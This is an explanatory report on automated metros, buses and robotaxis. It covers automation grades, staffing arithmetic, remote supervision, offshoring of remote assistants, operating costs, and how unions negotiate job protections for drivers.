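# Automated Public Transport and Drivers' Jobs: How Changes Are Negotiated with Trade Unions

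## Driverless trains, buses and taxis, and the people who drive now

In driverless public transport, a computer system drives the train, bus or taxi. Metro operators have run driverless trains since the early 1980s. Taxis with nobody at the wheel have appeared only in the past few years, and driverless buses are less developed than either. Driving is the most common job in the industry, so automation threatens more of its workers than any other new technology does. Many of those workers belong to unions, which have been bargaining with employers and governments over the change line by line and city by city. What they have to bargain about depends first on which of the driver's tasks the system takes over and whether anybody still has to ride along.

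### Grades of train automation

The scale for trains comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. The scale splits the work of running a train into four tasks and grades a line by how many a machine performs. The table follows *Adapting (to) Automation* (2023), a study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD.

| Grade of automation (GoA) | Starting the train | Stopping the train | Closing the doors | Dealing with a disruption |
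|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Machine | Machine | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Machine | Machine | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

At GoA1, the driver works the controls while a protection system checks that the train is running safely. The Paris operator RATP Group lists a line of this kind in Manila in *Automated metros* (2026). At GoA2, the train accelerates and brakes by itself, and the driver watches the track, works the doors and steps in when something goes wrong. The central section of the RER A, a Paris suburban railway with over a million passengers a day, has run like this since 2017. According to RATP Group, 90 per cent of the Paris metro network already had automatic driving with staff on board by 1979, so a machine has done most of the accelerating and braking there for over forty years while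 drivers stayed in the cab.

London's Docklands Light Railway is the usual example of GoA3. Its trains have no driver, but an attendant on board closes the doors and can take charge in an emergency. Line 14 of the Paris metro has been GoA4 since it opened in 1998. Its trains can run with no staff aboard, and staff in a control centre supervise every train.

Real lines don't always fit these grades neatly. Budapest's line 2 counts as GoA3 in *Digital Transformation and Social Dialogue in Urban Public Transport in Europe* (2020), a study commissioned jointly by the European federation of transport unions (ETF) and the international association of public transport operators and authorities (UITP). But a supervisor sits in the cab and monitors the train, which looks closer to GoA2 on the definitions above. Budapest's line 4, which opened in 2014, runs with no staff aboard. The step to GoA4 matters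 most for employment, because every lower grade still needs one person per train, whatever the job title.

### Levels of road automation

The engineering association SAE International maintains a separate automation scale for road vehicles, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives and the system helps, for example by keeping the car in its lane. At level 3, the system drives under restricted conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over on request. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system does all the driving within its "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and hours for which its makers built it. A level 5 vehicle could go anywhere a human driver can, but the International Transport Forum treats this level as more or less hypothetical.

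Road levels describe the vehicle and, unlike train grades, don't specify whether staff must be aboard. A level 4 bus may carry a safety operator who can take over from the system, or it may run with no company staff aboard while a remote supervisor in a control centre monitors it, perhaps along with several other buses. A bus with a safety operator still needs one worker per vehicle, so an announcement that a city has "level 4 buses" isn't enough to determine how jobs will be affected.

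### Why the metro came first

A metro train meets almost nothing unexpected. It runs on rails through a tunnel or along a viaduct, with no crossing traffic, and picks up passengers at fixed platforms, often behind glass screen doors that open only when a train is standing there. The main task left to automate is keeping trains apart. On Budapest's automated lines, according to ETF, each train continuously sends its exact position to the control system, which keeps other trains out of a stretch of track that moves along behind the train. This allows trains to run closer together than under older signalling with fixed sections, up to 30 an hour in Budapest.

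A driverless bus or taxi has to recognise cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers and predict what each will do next. Rain and low sun degrade its sensors, and road works, crashes and marathons change its route. The International Transport Forum adds that metros already had control rooms and station staff who could help passengers on driverless trains. On most buses and in most taxis, the driver is the company's only representative, so a driverless service must build remote monitoring and emergency response from scratch. The Forum also notes that people who distrust driverless metros can avoid riding them, but still have to share the streets with robotaxis.

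### How far each had got by late 2026

Metros are well ahead in automation, though most of the world's metro trains still have drivers. At the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 fully automated lines totalling 1,026 km, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). UITP expected that length to triple by 2023 if projects kept to plan. Instead it more than doubled, to 2,279 km in 60 urban areas at the end of 2023, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Fully automated lines then made up 11 per cent of the world's metro length and 14 per cent of its 831 lines.

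Most of the growth since then has been in China. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2025) counted 1,486 km of fully automatic line there at the end of 2024, including 426 km opened that year, in the annual survey *2024 年中国内地城市轨道交通运营线路概况*. By 30 June 2026 the figure was 2,074 km, on 71 lines in 25 cities, and some 1,925 km of that ran at GoA4, according to *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), a bulletin from CAMET, the national urban rail association. Even so, fully automatic lines made up under 16 per cent of the country's urban rail. The biggest addition outside China is in Riyadh, where six driverless lines cover 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)*.

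Adding the Chinese growth and Riyadh to UITP's last full count gives a world total of between 3,300 and 3,500 km in mid-2026. This sum is rough because the Chinese association counts some kinds of line that UITP leaves out. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), from RATP Dev, the Paris operator's international arm, gives a lower figure for the GoA4 network, "exceeding 2,300 km", but it counts only 1,000 km in China, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese counts.

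Bus services, by contrast, have seen "minimal automation deployment", according to Witsell and Onofrei (2025) in *Global Employment in Urban Public Transport*, a study for UITP and the International Transport Workers' Federation. Most automated bus services are small shuttles or pilot projects. The oldest commercial contract that ETF records dates from 2005, when the French company Transdev began running six automated vehicles over 1.8 km between a Rotterdam metro station and a business park. Those shuttles run largely in their own lane and can operate without a safety operator. Pilot projects in mixed traffic have normally kept one aboard, so they have replaced hardly any drivers so far. The European Union's transport strategy nevertheless has automated mobility "on a large scale" as a milestone for 2030, according to the European Commission's *Automation and digitalisation in transport*.

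Robotaxis have expanded fastest recently. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500, spread over 15 American metropolitan areas. Waymo also aimed to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would have meant doubling the fleet in ten weeks, so the targets are best read as ambitions.

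*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to report 1,528,823 driverless car rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. By comparison, line 1 of the Paris metro carries 750,000 passengers a day.

Chinese cities are also licensing automated vehicles in large numbers. Shanghai had issued 932 test and demonstration licences to 41 companies by the end of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Shanghai's Fully Unmanned Driving Operation Mileage Exceeds 5,000 km in 2025*. Because these licences are for testing and demonstration, the figure doesn't measure how many automated taxis are in service.

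### The workforce

Witsell and Onofrei estimate that about 9 million people worked in formal urban public transport in 2023, up from 7.3 million in 2009. About 6.5 million were in Asia and the Pacific and 1.2 million in Europe. They extrapolated from a limited sample of operators and left out most informal transport, such as the privately run minibuses that carry many of the passengers in African and South Asian cities.

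Drivers are the largest group of urban public transport employees in Europe, making up 60 to 80 per cent according to ETF. The share is much lower at metros than at bus companies, because a metro train carries far more people per driver than a bus and a metro needs many station and maintenance staff. Among the 27 organisations that answered the 2025 survey, many of which run rail services, drivers were only about 30 per cent of direct employees (80,581 out of 268,727). ETF's figure therefore fits bus companies, where automation has barely started, better than metros.

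The workforce is also getting older. Witsell and Onofrei found that 28 per cent of workers were 55 or over in 2023, against 18 per cent in 2018. The size of that rise calls for some caution, because it is large for five years and the data come from 33 organisations, but the direction is not in doubt. They expect nearly a quarter of the workforce to need replacing between 2023 and 2033, mostly because of retirement. A chapter of the International Transport Forum's 2023 study gives the share of Europe's transport workers over the age of 50 as 37 per cent. The study's summary wrongly gives the share older than 45 in 2019 as 52 per cent, which is the chapter's figure for France.

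Drivers' age matters to any negotiation because an employer can shrink an old workforce through retirements, without dismissing anyone. But retirements can also worsen a shortage of drivers, and the European Commission's *Road ahead* (2025) reports that public transport systems in Europe are already cutting services because they have too few.

Most drivers are men. Women hold about 20 per cent of transport jobs worldwide, by the International Transport Forum's figures, and 22 per cent of those in formal urban public transport, up from 14 per cent in the previous count. Their share of drivers is lower, at 11 per cent (9,258 of 80,581) in the survey by Witsell and Onofrei. Outside the big formal operators, women's share of the whole workforce may be far lower than 22 per cent. In land passenger transport for tourism, women are 3 per cent of all workers worldwide, according to the University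 of Surrey's *Women hold just 3% of jobs in tourism's biggest transport sector*.

### Unions, employers and the people behind them

A trade union is an organisation of workers that bargains with employers on its members' behalf and can usually call a strike. The bargaining produces a collective agreement, a contract on pay and conditions between the union and one or more employers. A works council is a body elected by all the employees of a company, union members or not, with a legal right to be informed, to be consulted or, on some subjects, to give or refuse consent. Works councils are common in Germany and the Netherlands and almost unknown in the United States. Social dialogue is any discussion or negotiation between employers and unions, sometimes including government. Witsell and Onofrei estimate that about 60 per cent of urban public transport workers belong to a union. The share is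 71 per cent in North America, 68 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa.

It is often not obvious who employs the drivers. A public authority typically plans and pays for the network, while an operator runs the service and employs the drivers. The operator may be a public company or a private contractor on a fixed-term contract. In Budapest the city owns the metro, one company manages transport and another operates the trains. In the Paris region the transport authority, Île-de-France Mobilités, voted in 2022 to automate metro line 13, but RATP employs the drivers. In Melbourne a joint venture of RATP Dev and a construction firm will run a new driverless line under a fifteen-year concession.

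A union may have to negotiate with a contractor that did not decide to automate and does not control the money to soften the effects. A contractor's promise of a job for life is also worth little after the contract ends, unless the authority binds the next contractor to it.

### What "socially acceptable" means

The phrase has no fixed legal meaning. In negotiations over automation people generally use it for a change that meets three conditions.

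- **No forced dismissals.** The employer rules out compulsory redundancy, which is dismissal against the worker's wishes because the job no longer exists. It can still cut posts through attrition, by not replacing people who retire or resign, and through redeployment, by moving drivers to other work in the company.
- **No loss of pay.** A driver who moves to a job in a lower pay band keeps the old wage, for a set time or for good. This is pay protection.
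- **A say in the process.** Workers' representatives take part before the employer has settled the plans, while there is still something to change.

Unions and employers can agree on much of this in general terms. In the preface to their joint study, ETF and UITP call for a "just transition" in which "nobody is left behind", with both sides involved from the beginning. They do not specify how many jobs would be guaranteed or for how long, and bargaining starts with those terms.

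The three conditions protect drivers employed on the day of the agreement but do not preserve their posts, so a company can honour all three and still employ far fewer drivers twenty years later. A union that cares about future members may well refuse a deal that its present members would accept. Passengers and taxpayers also have a stake, since they may have to pay for the protected wages.

All three conditions also assume that the driver has an employer. Train drivers are mostly employees, as the International Transport Forum points out, and a rail company can retrain them or give them other work. But a substantial share of road drivers are self-employed, and a taxi driver who owns the car has no company to ask for a new job, a protected wage or a place in the negotiations.

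## How automation changes the work and the number of staff

A driver does several tasks, and automation takes over only some of them. A computer steers and brakes, while staff in a control centre or out on the line do much of the rest. Some tasks are no longer done at all unless the operator assigns them to someone. The number of jobs that remain depends largely on how the operator divides up the tasks that the computer doesn't do.

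### Who does each task afterwards

| Task | Metro train with no staff aboard (GoA4) | Taxi or bus with no staff aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and stopping | Train control system | Automated driving system |
| Doors | Train and platform systems, with a controller stepping in if they jam | The vehicle |
| Watching the track or road | Platform barriers and sensors | Cameras, radar and laser sensors, with a remote supervisor advising when the system is unsure |
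| Incidents | Control centre, then mobile staff | Remote supervisor, then a field crew |
| Fares | Machines and gates, with roaming staff checking tickets | App or card reader |
| Helping and reassuring passengers | Control centre by intercom, plus station and mobile staff | Staff at the other end of a call |

The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, reproduces the twelve functions listed in the standard for train automation grades. At GoA4, the system performs eleven of them. The twelfth, detecting and managing emergencies, may be done by the system, by staff in the control centre, or by both. Short summaries of the grades omit this exception and list every task at GoA4 as automated.

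Even the automated functions need people when something goes wrong. Under the British guidance, a train whose doors fail to close after a set number of attempts must stay where it is and alert the control centre. An authorised person must then record the likely cause, how it was resolved and that the train can safely continue. The same applies to a train that has braked for an obstacle. A driver could often resolve such problems by looking out of the cab.

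Drivers also do useful things that nobody counts as a task. The Office of Rail and Road gives the examples of noticing track defects and severe weather, and responding to how people behave. It expects operators to consider replacing this informal monitoring, for example with cameras at critical points.

It is debatable how much help passengers lose in an emergency when a train has no driver. On most subways, passengers can reach the driver only by intercom, and the driver can do little except call for help, according to Human Transit's *Frequency and Freedom on Driverless Rapid Transit*. On Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain, the same button connects to a control centre, where staff are likely to have a better view of the emergency and of the help available. This argument is reasonable for a passenger who falls ill while everything else is working, but weaker when the system itself has failed.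 UITP (2021), which promotes metro automation, accepts that big failures still require staff with the right profile and training. An automated line therefore has to keep staff ready for rare events.

Buses are harder to leave unstaffed. Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022) predicted in *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, a Carnegie Mellon University policy brief, that buses and vans would very probably still need skilled operators. The growth of robotaxis since then has weakened the technical part of their argument. But they also argued that somebody has to support passengers and keep order inside the vehicle. Better driving software doesn't remove that need, which arises more often on a bus full of strangers than in a taxi.

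Drivers had already been losing the task of selling tickets. British buses once carried a second worker, usually a woman, called a "clippie", who collected the fares. ETF counts her job among those that have disappeared. Cards and phone apps are now reducing the ticket sales that drivers still handle.

### How many people it takes

The basic staffing sum is short:

**drivers needed = vehicle-hours per year ÷ driving hours per driver per year**

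A line with 30 trains running 19 hours a day, all year, operates for 30 × 19 × 365 = 208,050 vehicle-hours. If each driver spends 1,000 hours a year driving, and the rest of the working year goes on leave, sickness, training, breaks and waiting between trips, the line needs about 208 drivers, or about seven per train. These inputs are illustrative. A real timetable would have fewer trains in the evening, and driving hours vary with the collective agreement.

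If every train has an attendant, the service still needs 208 employees. If remote supervisors each watch ten trains instead, it needs three supervisors on duty at a time and about 21 on the payroll.

Staff numbers fall most when each person first takes on more than one vehicle. Going from one vehicle per person to two removes 104 posts, while going from ten to twenty removes only about ten. For a union, whether each vehicle keeps its own worker therefore matters far more than whether a supervisor watches ten vehicles or twenty.

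The operator also needs staff besides the 21 supervisors. If it keeps 12 mobile staff on duty along the line, on the same working hours, it needs another 83 people, for a total of 104, half the original number of drivers. With 24 mobile staff on duty, the total would be about 187, leaving little saving. The number of people an operator wants within reach of a stalled train can affect how many staff it needs more than anything in the software.

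### What metros have reported

The best measurement across many lines is *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015), which is now over ten years old. The researchers sent questionnaires to metros in two international benchmarking groups, the Community of Metros and Nova, and interviewed their staff. From data on 23 lines, they concluded that running trains unattended could cut staff numbers by 30 to 70 per cent. The saving in wage costs depended on whether the remaining staff were paid more.

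The range is wide partly because "unattended line" can mean different things. Lines with staff at the stations but none on the trains still saved 30 per cent, according to a press summary of the study reposted on SkyriseCities (2020). The summary is a second-hand source, but the pattern makes sense, since an operator that also removes station staff can cut more posts.

Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* describes research on unattended lines, presented in 2015, that compared the total number of operational staff with the number of stations and trains in service. The 30 to 70 per cent figure appears to be based on this ratio. The ratio allows a fair comparison between long and short lines, but it doesn't measure dismissals or even lost posts.

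A hypothetical line with 200 operational staff, 20 stations and 20 trains has five workers per station or train. If automation lets the operator run 30 trains with the same staff, the figure falls to four. Staffing has then dropped by 20 per cent on this measure, even though nobody has lost a job. The measure may also leave out maintenance workers, because metros don't normally class them as operational staff.

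The range also needs to be handled with care because the metros supplied the data themselves, and the staffing research included levels that some of them had only planned. Comparing lines can also confuse the effects of automation with those of age, because many automated lines are new and had modern stations and flexible job descriptions from the start. Counting staff before and after automation on a converted line, such as line 1 in Paris, is a cleaner test. Cohen and colleagues called for statistical analysis once there was enough data.

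Nobody seems to have published a better range since. The Community of Metros studied good practice among fifteen metros in 2016 and carried out a newer study that drew on a workshop in Madrid in March 2025, but its public summaries give no new staffing ratios. *The Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources* (Shinde and Marinov, 2023) forecasts a gradual decline in operational roles, but only for one network, the West Midlands Metro in England. The figure of "30 to 70 per cent" is best read as the range that a group of metros reported or expected around 2015, and an operator that promises a particular saving should support it with its own rosters.

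### Attendants on trains that can run without them

Some operators have the technology to run trains without staff on board but choose not to. The Community of Metros found that some metros put an attendant on every train of a GoA4 line, and its researchers coined the term "Attended GoA4" for this. The official grades are based on the assumption that anyone working on board is needed to run the train, but these attendants are there for other reasons, such as customer service.

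Metros may also put staff on board as a precaution just after opening, so that they can respond quickly while the service is still unstable. ETF reports that stewards, often former drivers, rode on newly automated metros during the introductory phase. This helps the operator reassure passengers and gives the drivers temporary work. The operator can easily withdraw the stewards once the service is stable, unless an agreement or a law on crew size prevents it.

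London's Docklands Light Railway counts as GoA3 because its attendants close the doors. But its designers made it capable of running unattended from the outset, and the Office of Rail and Road considers that it could technically operate at GoA4 if required. The attendants' jobs therefore depend on a choice about how to run the railway, which a future operator could try to change.

### Barcelona's technicians and Milan's stewards

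Barcelona went furthest in designing a new job around the automated train. Its public operator, Transports Metropolitans de Barcelona (TMB), opened the first part of a driverless line in December 2009 and converted the short line 11 at about the same time. The automated lines have one field job, the operation technician, in place of the separate drivers, ticket sellers and station staff that older lines had.

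*First year of automation is a success for Barcelona* (Intelligent Transport, 2011), by TMB's director of automated lines, Ramón Malla, describes the technicians' work. They look after passengers, restart failed equipment and deal with trains in trouble. If a train has to leave service, they can drive it manually. Each technician works in a zone of neighbouring stations and has a list of duties for the shift, such as checking equipment. The control centre tracks where the technicians are and sends the nearest one to an incident. Three main shifts cover the day, and two more overlap them at busy times so that the number of staff on duty follows the number of passengers.

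With no driver at the scene, the operator needs a trained person who can get there quickly, which is easier if every field worker can do every job. Line 11 still needed a technician on the train at first. One of its five stations had no platform doors, so staff drove that stretch manually, and the trains lacked equipment for speaking to passengers remotely.

Malla (2014), in *TMB*, reported that after four years the automated lines had fewer technical incidents than conventional lines, though these could be more complex to resolve. The Community of Metros also observed that automated lines elsewhere were generally more reliable but that their incidents were sometimes harder to manage. Malla reported much lower absenteeism on the automated lines too, and took it as a sign of motivation. He gave no figures, and he had built the system. The lines were also new and had a newly trained workforce,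 so the new job may not be the only reason for the lower absenteeism.

According to ETF, Milan's operator ATM places stewards along the driverless line to help passengers and to help restart the system after an incident. The work changed more in the control centre, where staff who used to deal with a fairly simple system now control train movements and power, watch passengers on camera, handle alarms and manage the stewards. They have to do several of these tasks at once, and they need more technical and IT knowledge than before.

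### Skill, stress and monotony

Whether this makes the work more skilled depends on the worker. People interviewed in Barcelona for the Railway and Transport Strategy Centre's *The Operator's Story* (2017) said that automation reduced the skill needed to operate a train. TMB believed this made multi-skilled staff possible, because if driving takes less expertise, the same person can also run a station. The technician's whole job may well demand more than a driver's did, but the part that only drivers could do is now easier to learn, so drivers have lost some of the power they had when they could stop the service as a group without help from other staff.

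The new work also suits some people better than others. ETF points out that drivers who move to customer service or security need rather different skills, and warns of frustration when companies plan such transfers badly. The same study describes a survey of bus drivers by the University of Applied Sciences Fresenius in Germany, in which drivers saw mastering a large vehicle by themselves as a core part of their profession. To them, a steward's job might feel like a demotion even if it were more pleasant by most measures.

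The change seems to improve physical working conditions. Metro drivers sit alone in a cab for hours, whereas roving staff move about the line, have varied duties and meet people. However, the employer now knows where they are all day and may give them more tasks than they can comfortably do. ETF expects disputes over whether this mix of tasks belongs in a higher or lower wage group.

Monotony is a greater worry where a person stays in the vehicle as a safety operator. The operator has to watch a system that nearly always works and react at once when it doesn't. According to research cited by Martelaro and colleagues, people react more slowly the longer they have been disengaged from driving, and the moments when they have to take over tend to be the hardest. In Las Vegas in 2017, an automated shuttle stopped correctly for a truck backing up. The attendant, who had three years' experience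 of driving full-size buses, pressed the emergency button but had no time to switch to manual control, and the truck hit the shuttle.

Some evidence points the other way. The Fresenius researchers measured the brain activity of a driver in the second of two linked trucks on a German motorway, which followed the first automatically. They found no difference in fatigue or stress compared with ordinary driving, and drivers who took part became much more favourable to the technology. But following another truck on a motorway is very different from supervising a bus in city traffic, and test drives are too short to show the effects of years of supervision.

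### Remote supervisors on the road

Taking the safety operator out of a road vehicle moves part of the job to a control centre. The remote supervisor's work there is usually closer to answering questions than to driving. In an example from a letter the robotaxi company Motional sent to the US Senate, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the centre a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The supervisor approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car carries out the chosen plan only if its own sensors show that it is safe.

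Companies differ in how much control they give a remote supervisor over the car. Tesla's supervisors can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on replies from seven American companies. Waymo allows some of its US staff to move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane, but told the senator that they had never done so in on-road operations, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

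Since a 2021 amendment, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have "technical supervision" by a person who can switch the function off and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it is stuck. If the vehicle has put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once and take any steps needed for road safety. The act does not require constant watching or limit the number of vehicles per supervisor, so it does not determine how many supervisors will be employed.

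Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most useful public figure on staff numbers. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents respond to requests from the cars, whereas the supervisors in the staffing example watch continuously. At 400,000 rides a week, each ride accounts for less than two minutes of an agent's time on duty, including time spent waiting.

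The ratio of one agent to 43 cars overstates the reduction in jobs because it counts only the agents on duty at one time. Filling 70 seats day and night takes 613,200 hours a year. If each agent works 1,600 to 2,000 hours a year, Waymo needs about 310 to 380 agents, or one for every eight to ten cars. Some of the 3,000 cars will also have been charging or under repair at any given moment, and both ratios exclude the staff who clean, repair or retrieve the cars. It is also unclear whether the ratio of agents on duty to cars stayed the same as the fleet grew to about 4,000 by October.

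Comparisons with other companies are hardly possible. Markey asked all seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and all refused to say. He also asked for their rules on how many vehicles each person may handle, but the driverless truck company Aurora gave no number and the shuttle company May Mobility called the information confidential. Without these data, a union or a transport authority can't easily judge whether a proposed ratio is safe or whether supervisors will have time to think.

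The letters disclose more about working conditions. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour day and night shifts, three or four days a week, in a "sanitized" workspace where the company restricts phones and irrelevant conversation. May Mobility's staff work much shorter shifts and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, in a room insulated from noise and office traffic. Such rules help staff concentrate, but they also make the job isolating, with no passengers and little talk among colleagues.

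Former drivers can get this work in some places. Aurora has retrained some of its own vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistance specialists. May Mobility asks for experience in remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field, which would rule out many bus drivers. Even with open recruitment, most drivers could not move into these jobs, since a control centre that replaces 208 drivers with 21 supervisors has room for only about one in ten of them.

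### When the control centre is abroad

Unlike a bus driver, a remote supervisor doesn't have to be where the bus is, so the work could be moved to another country. *Automation & Digitalisation*, by the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), lists moving remote-controlled operations abroad among the uses of technology that unions should prevent.

Some remote work for robotaxis is already done overseas. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Markey's office later found that half of Waymo's remote assistants are overseas. They must hold a local driving licence but do not need an American one.

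Markey, a critic of the industry, objects to Waymo's use of overseas staff mainly for safety and security reasons. Signals take about 250 milliseconds to reach these staff, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents give advice rather than drive, and no research or federal standard has set a limit on the delay for giving advice. Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance, and it keeps the team that handles collisions and emergency services in the United States.

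Remote assistants can cause harm even when they only give advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. Markey's office does not know whether that assistant held an American licence, so the case is stronger evidence that the job is important than that doing it from abroad is dangerous.

The other six companies keep all their remote staff in the United States, which suggests that moving the work overseas is a business decision rather than a technical necessity. A union can try to bargain over where the work is done, or a transport authority can specify the control centre's location in an operator's contract. The technicians' jobs in Barcelona are less likely to be moved overseas, because somebody has to be close enough to reach the train.

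## Operating costs, service levels and total employment

Replacing drivers with remote supervisors who each oversee several buses saves money. A transport authority can use the saving to buy more service or cut its subsidy, an operator can keep it as profit, and a union can bargain for a share in pay. The total number of jobs depends on these choices, even when the buses and software are the same.

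### A worked example

Suppose a bus operator employs 100 drivers and 50 maintenance and cleaning staff. Running one bus for one hour costs 1 unit, and the driver accounts for half of that. After automation, each remote supervisor looks after five buses and earns the same as a driver, so supervision costs 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1. Sensors, software and their upkeep add another 0.1. An hour of service then costs

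**1 − 0.5 (driver) + 0.1 (supervisor) + 0.1 (equipment) = 0.7**

If the authority keeps its budget and spends the whole saving on service, it can buy 43 per cent more vehicle-hours (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). A bus that came every ten minutes can then come every seven. The bigger service needs about 29 supervisors in place of the 100 drivers. Maintenance and cleaning posts increase with the hours run, from 50 to 71.

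| Use of the saving | Vehicle-hours | Drivers or supervisors | Stewards aboard | Maintenance and cleaning | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| All on more service | 143 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 100 |
| Half on more service | 121 | 24 | 0 | 61 | 85 |
| None on service or staff | 100 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| All on stewards at a driver's pay | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 130 |

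The operator loses 50 posts if it spends all the savings on extra service and 80 if it spends none of them that way. Spending the savings on stewards preserves the most jobs, because nearly all the money goes on wages, whereas an extra hour of service also requires energy, parts and a bus. But passengers then wait as long as before, and only 60 per cent of buses have a steward aboard.

Restoring the original 150 posts through more service alone would require 2.14 times the old vehicle-hours and a budget 50 per cent larger than before. The savings from automation can therefore pay for enough extra service to reduce the job losses, but not enough to prevent them.

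Finance ministries have a strong reason to prefer a lower subsidy. If fares cover half the old cost, the subsidy is 50 out of every 100 units, and using the whole saving of 30 units to reduce it cuts it by 60 per cent. A 25 per cent raise for all 20 remaining supervisors would take only 2.5 of those 30 units. A union could therefore win a large raise for the new grade while most of the saving goes elsewhere.

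Contracts affect who gets the saving from automation first. An operator paid a fixed fee keeps the saving as profit until the contract ends. Rival bidders will then probably pass it on to the authority by offering lower prices. If the authority wants the saving spent on buses or jobs sooner, it has to write that into the contract before automation starts.

### Changing the supervision ratio and the equipment cost

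In the next table, the budget stays the same and the whole saving goes into service. The supervisor columns show how many people replace the original 100 drivers.

| Buses per supervisor | Change in hours, equipment at 0.1 | Supervisors | Change in hours, equipment at 0.2 | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9% | 91 | −17% | 83 |
| 2 | +18% | 59 | +5% | 53 |
| 5 | +43% | 29 | +25% | 25 |
| 10 | +54% | 15 | +33% | 13 |
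| 20 | +60% | 8 | +38% | 7 |

Automation costs more than ordinary driving when each bus still carries a safety operator, so a transport operator's only financial reason to run buses this way is to prepare for removing the safety operators. Moving from five buses per supervisor to ten nearly halves the number of supervisors but provides only 8 per cent more service, so passengers would lose little if a union kept the ratio at five. Doubling the cost of the equipment would affect them more, cutting the increase in service from 43 per cent to 25 per cent.

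### How the example compares with real buses

Half is a reasonable estimate of drivers' share of bus operating costs in a rich country. Tirachini and Antoniou (2020), in *The economics of automated public transport*, put the share at 40 to 70 per cent in Singapore and Australia, depending on the type of bus, and at 53 per cent in Japan. In Santiago, where wages are lower, it is about a third.

They also calculated the hourly cost of electric vehicles in Munich and Santiago item by item. A standard 12-metre bus in Munich costs €36.30 an hour, including €15.30 for the driver. Automation equipment adds €2.80, or 8 per cent of the total, close to the tenth in the example. The automated bus would cost €23.80 an hour with no driving cost and €31.50 with half the driving cost remaining.

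If one supervisor on a driver's pay oversees five buses, the cost in Munich falls to about €26.90. The old budget then buys 35 per cent more service and employs 27 supervisors for every 100 drivers they replace. In Santiago, the same change lowers the cost from €22.10 to €19.10, so the old budget buys only 15 per cent more service and employs 23 supervisors for every 100 drivers. A low-wage city such as Santiago would thus lose slightly more jobs for less than half the gain in service.

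The Munich wage figure is probably too low. Tirachini and Antoniou derive €15.30 an hour from a gross salary of €2,700 a month, which implies 176 hours a month at the wheel, with no holidays, sick days or waiting between trips. If a driver spends 1,000 hours a year at the wheel, as in the earlier staffing example, the same salary comes to €32.40 per driving hour, or 61 per cent of the bus's cost, before the employer's social contributions. The saving would then be larger than with their wage figure.

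The French transport ministry's figures are much less encouraging. *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document from the ministry's transport directorate (DGITM), compares ten automated buses with ten conventional ones giving the same service. The automated service has remote operators as well as field operators who travel to stranded buses. It saves nothing when each remote operator and each field operator covers five 12-metre buses, and 15 per cent when each covers ten.

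The French model differs from the worked example in three costs. Remote operators are paid 25 per cent more than drivers, and field operators cost one and a half times as much per hour as a driver, including their travel and tools. The technology is also more expensive, at about €45,000 per bus per year. This covers €150,000 per bus spread over ten years, €12,000 a year for software, annual maintenance at a tenth of the equipment's price, and a share of a €300,000 set-up cost. The three drivers needed to staff a bus cost €120,000 a year, so the technology costs more than a third as much as the drivers, compared with a fifth in the example. With these inputs, the example's cost per hour returns to roughly 1.

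DGITM also cites research finding that one person can handle only five to nine vehicles at once, so its column for ten vehicles is slightly beyond what it considers realistic. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars for each agent on duty suggests that this limit may be too cautious where staff only answer requests from the vehicles. The cost of field staff is harder to avoid and depends on how often the system fails. If the company needs four remote and three field operators on duty to keep interruptions rare, ten buses cost 22 per cent more than with drivers. With two remote operators and one field operator, they cost 8 per cent less.

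Sharing field staff with ordinary bus services improves the result to a 14 to 16 per cent saving, which gives large operators with existing street teams an advantage over small new ones. These figures rest on cost assumptions for around 2030 that the ministry developed with French industry, and nobody has yet tested them on a full-size driverless bus network.

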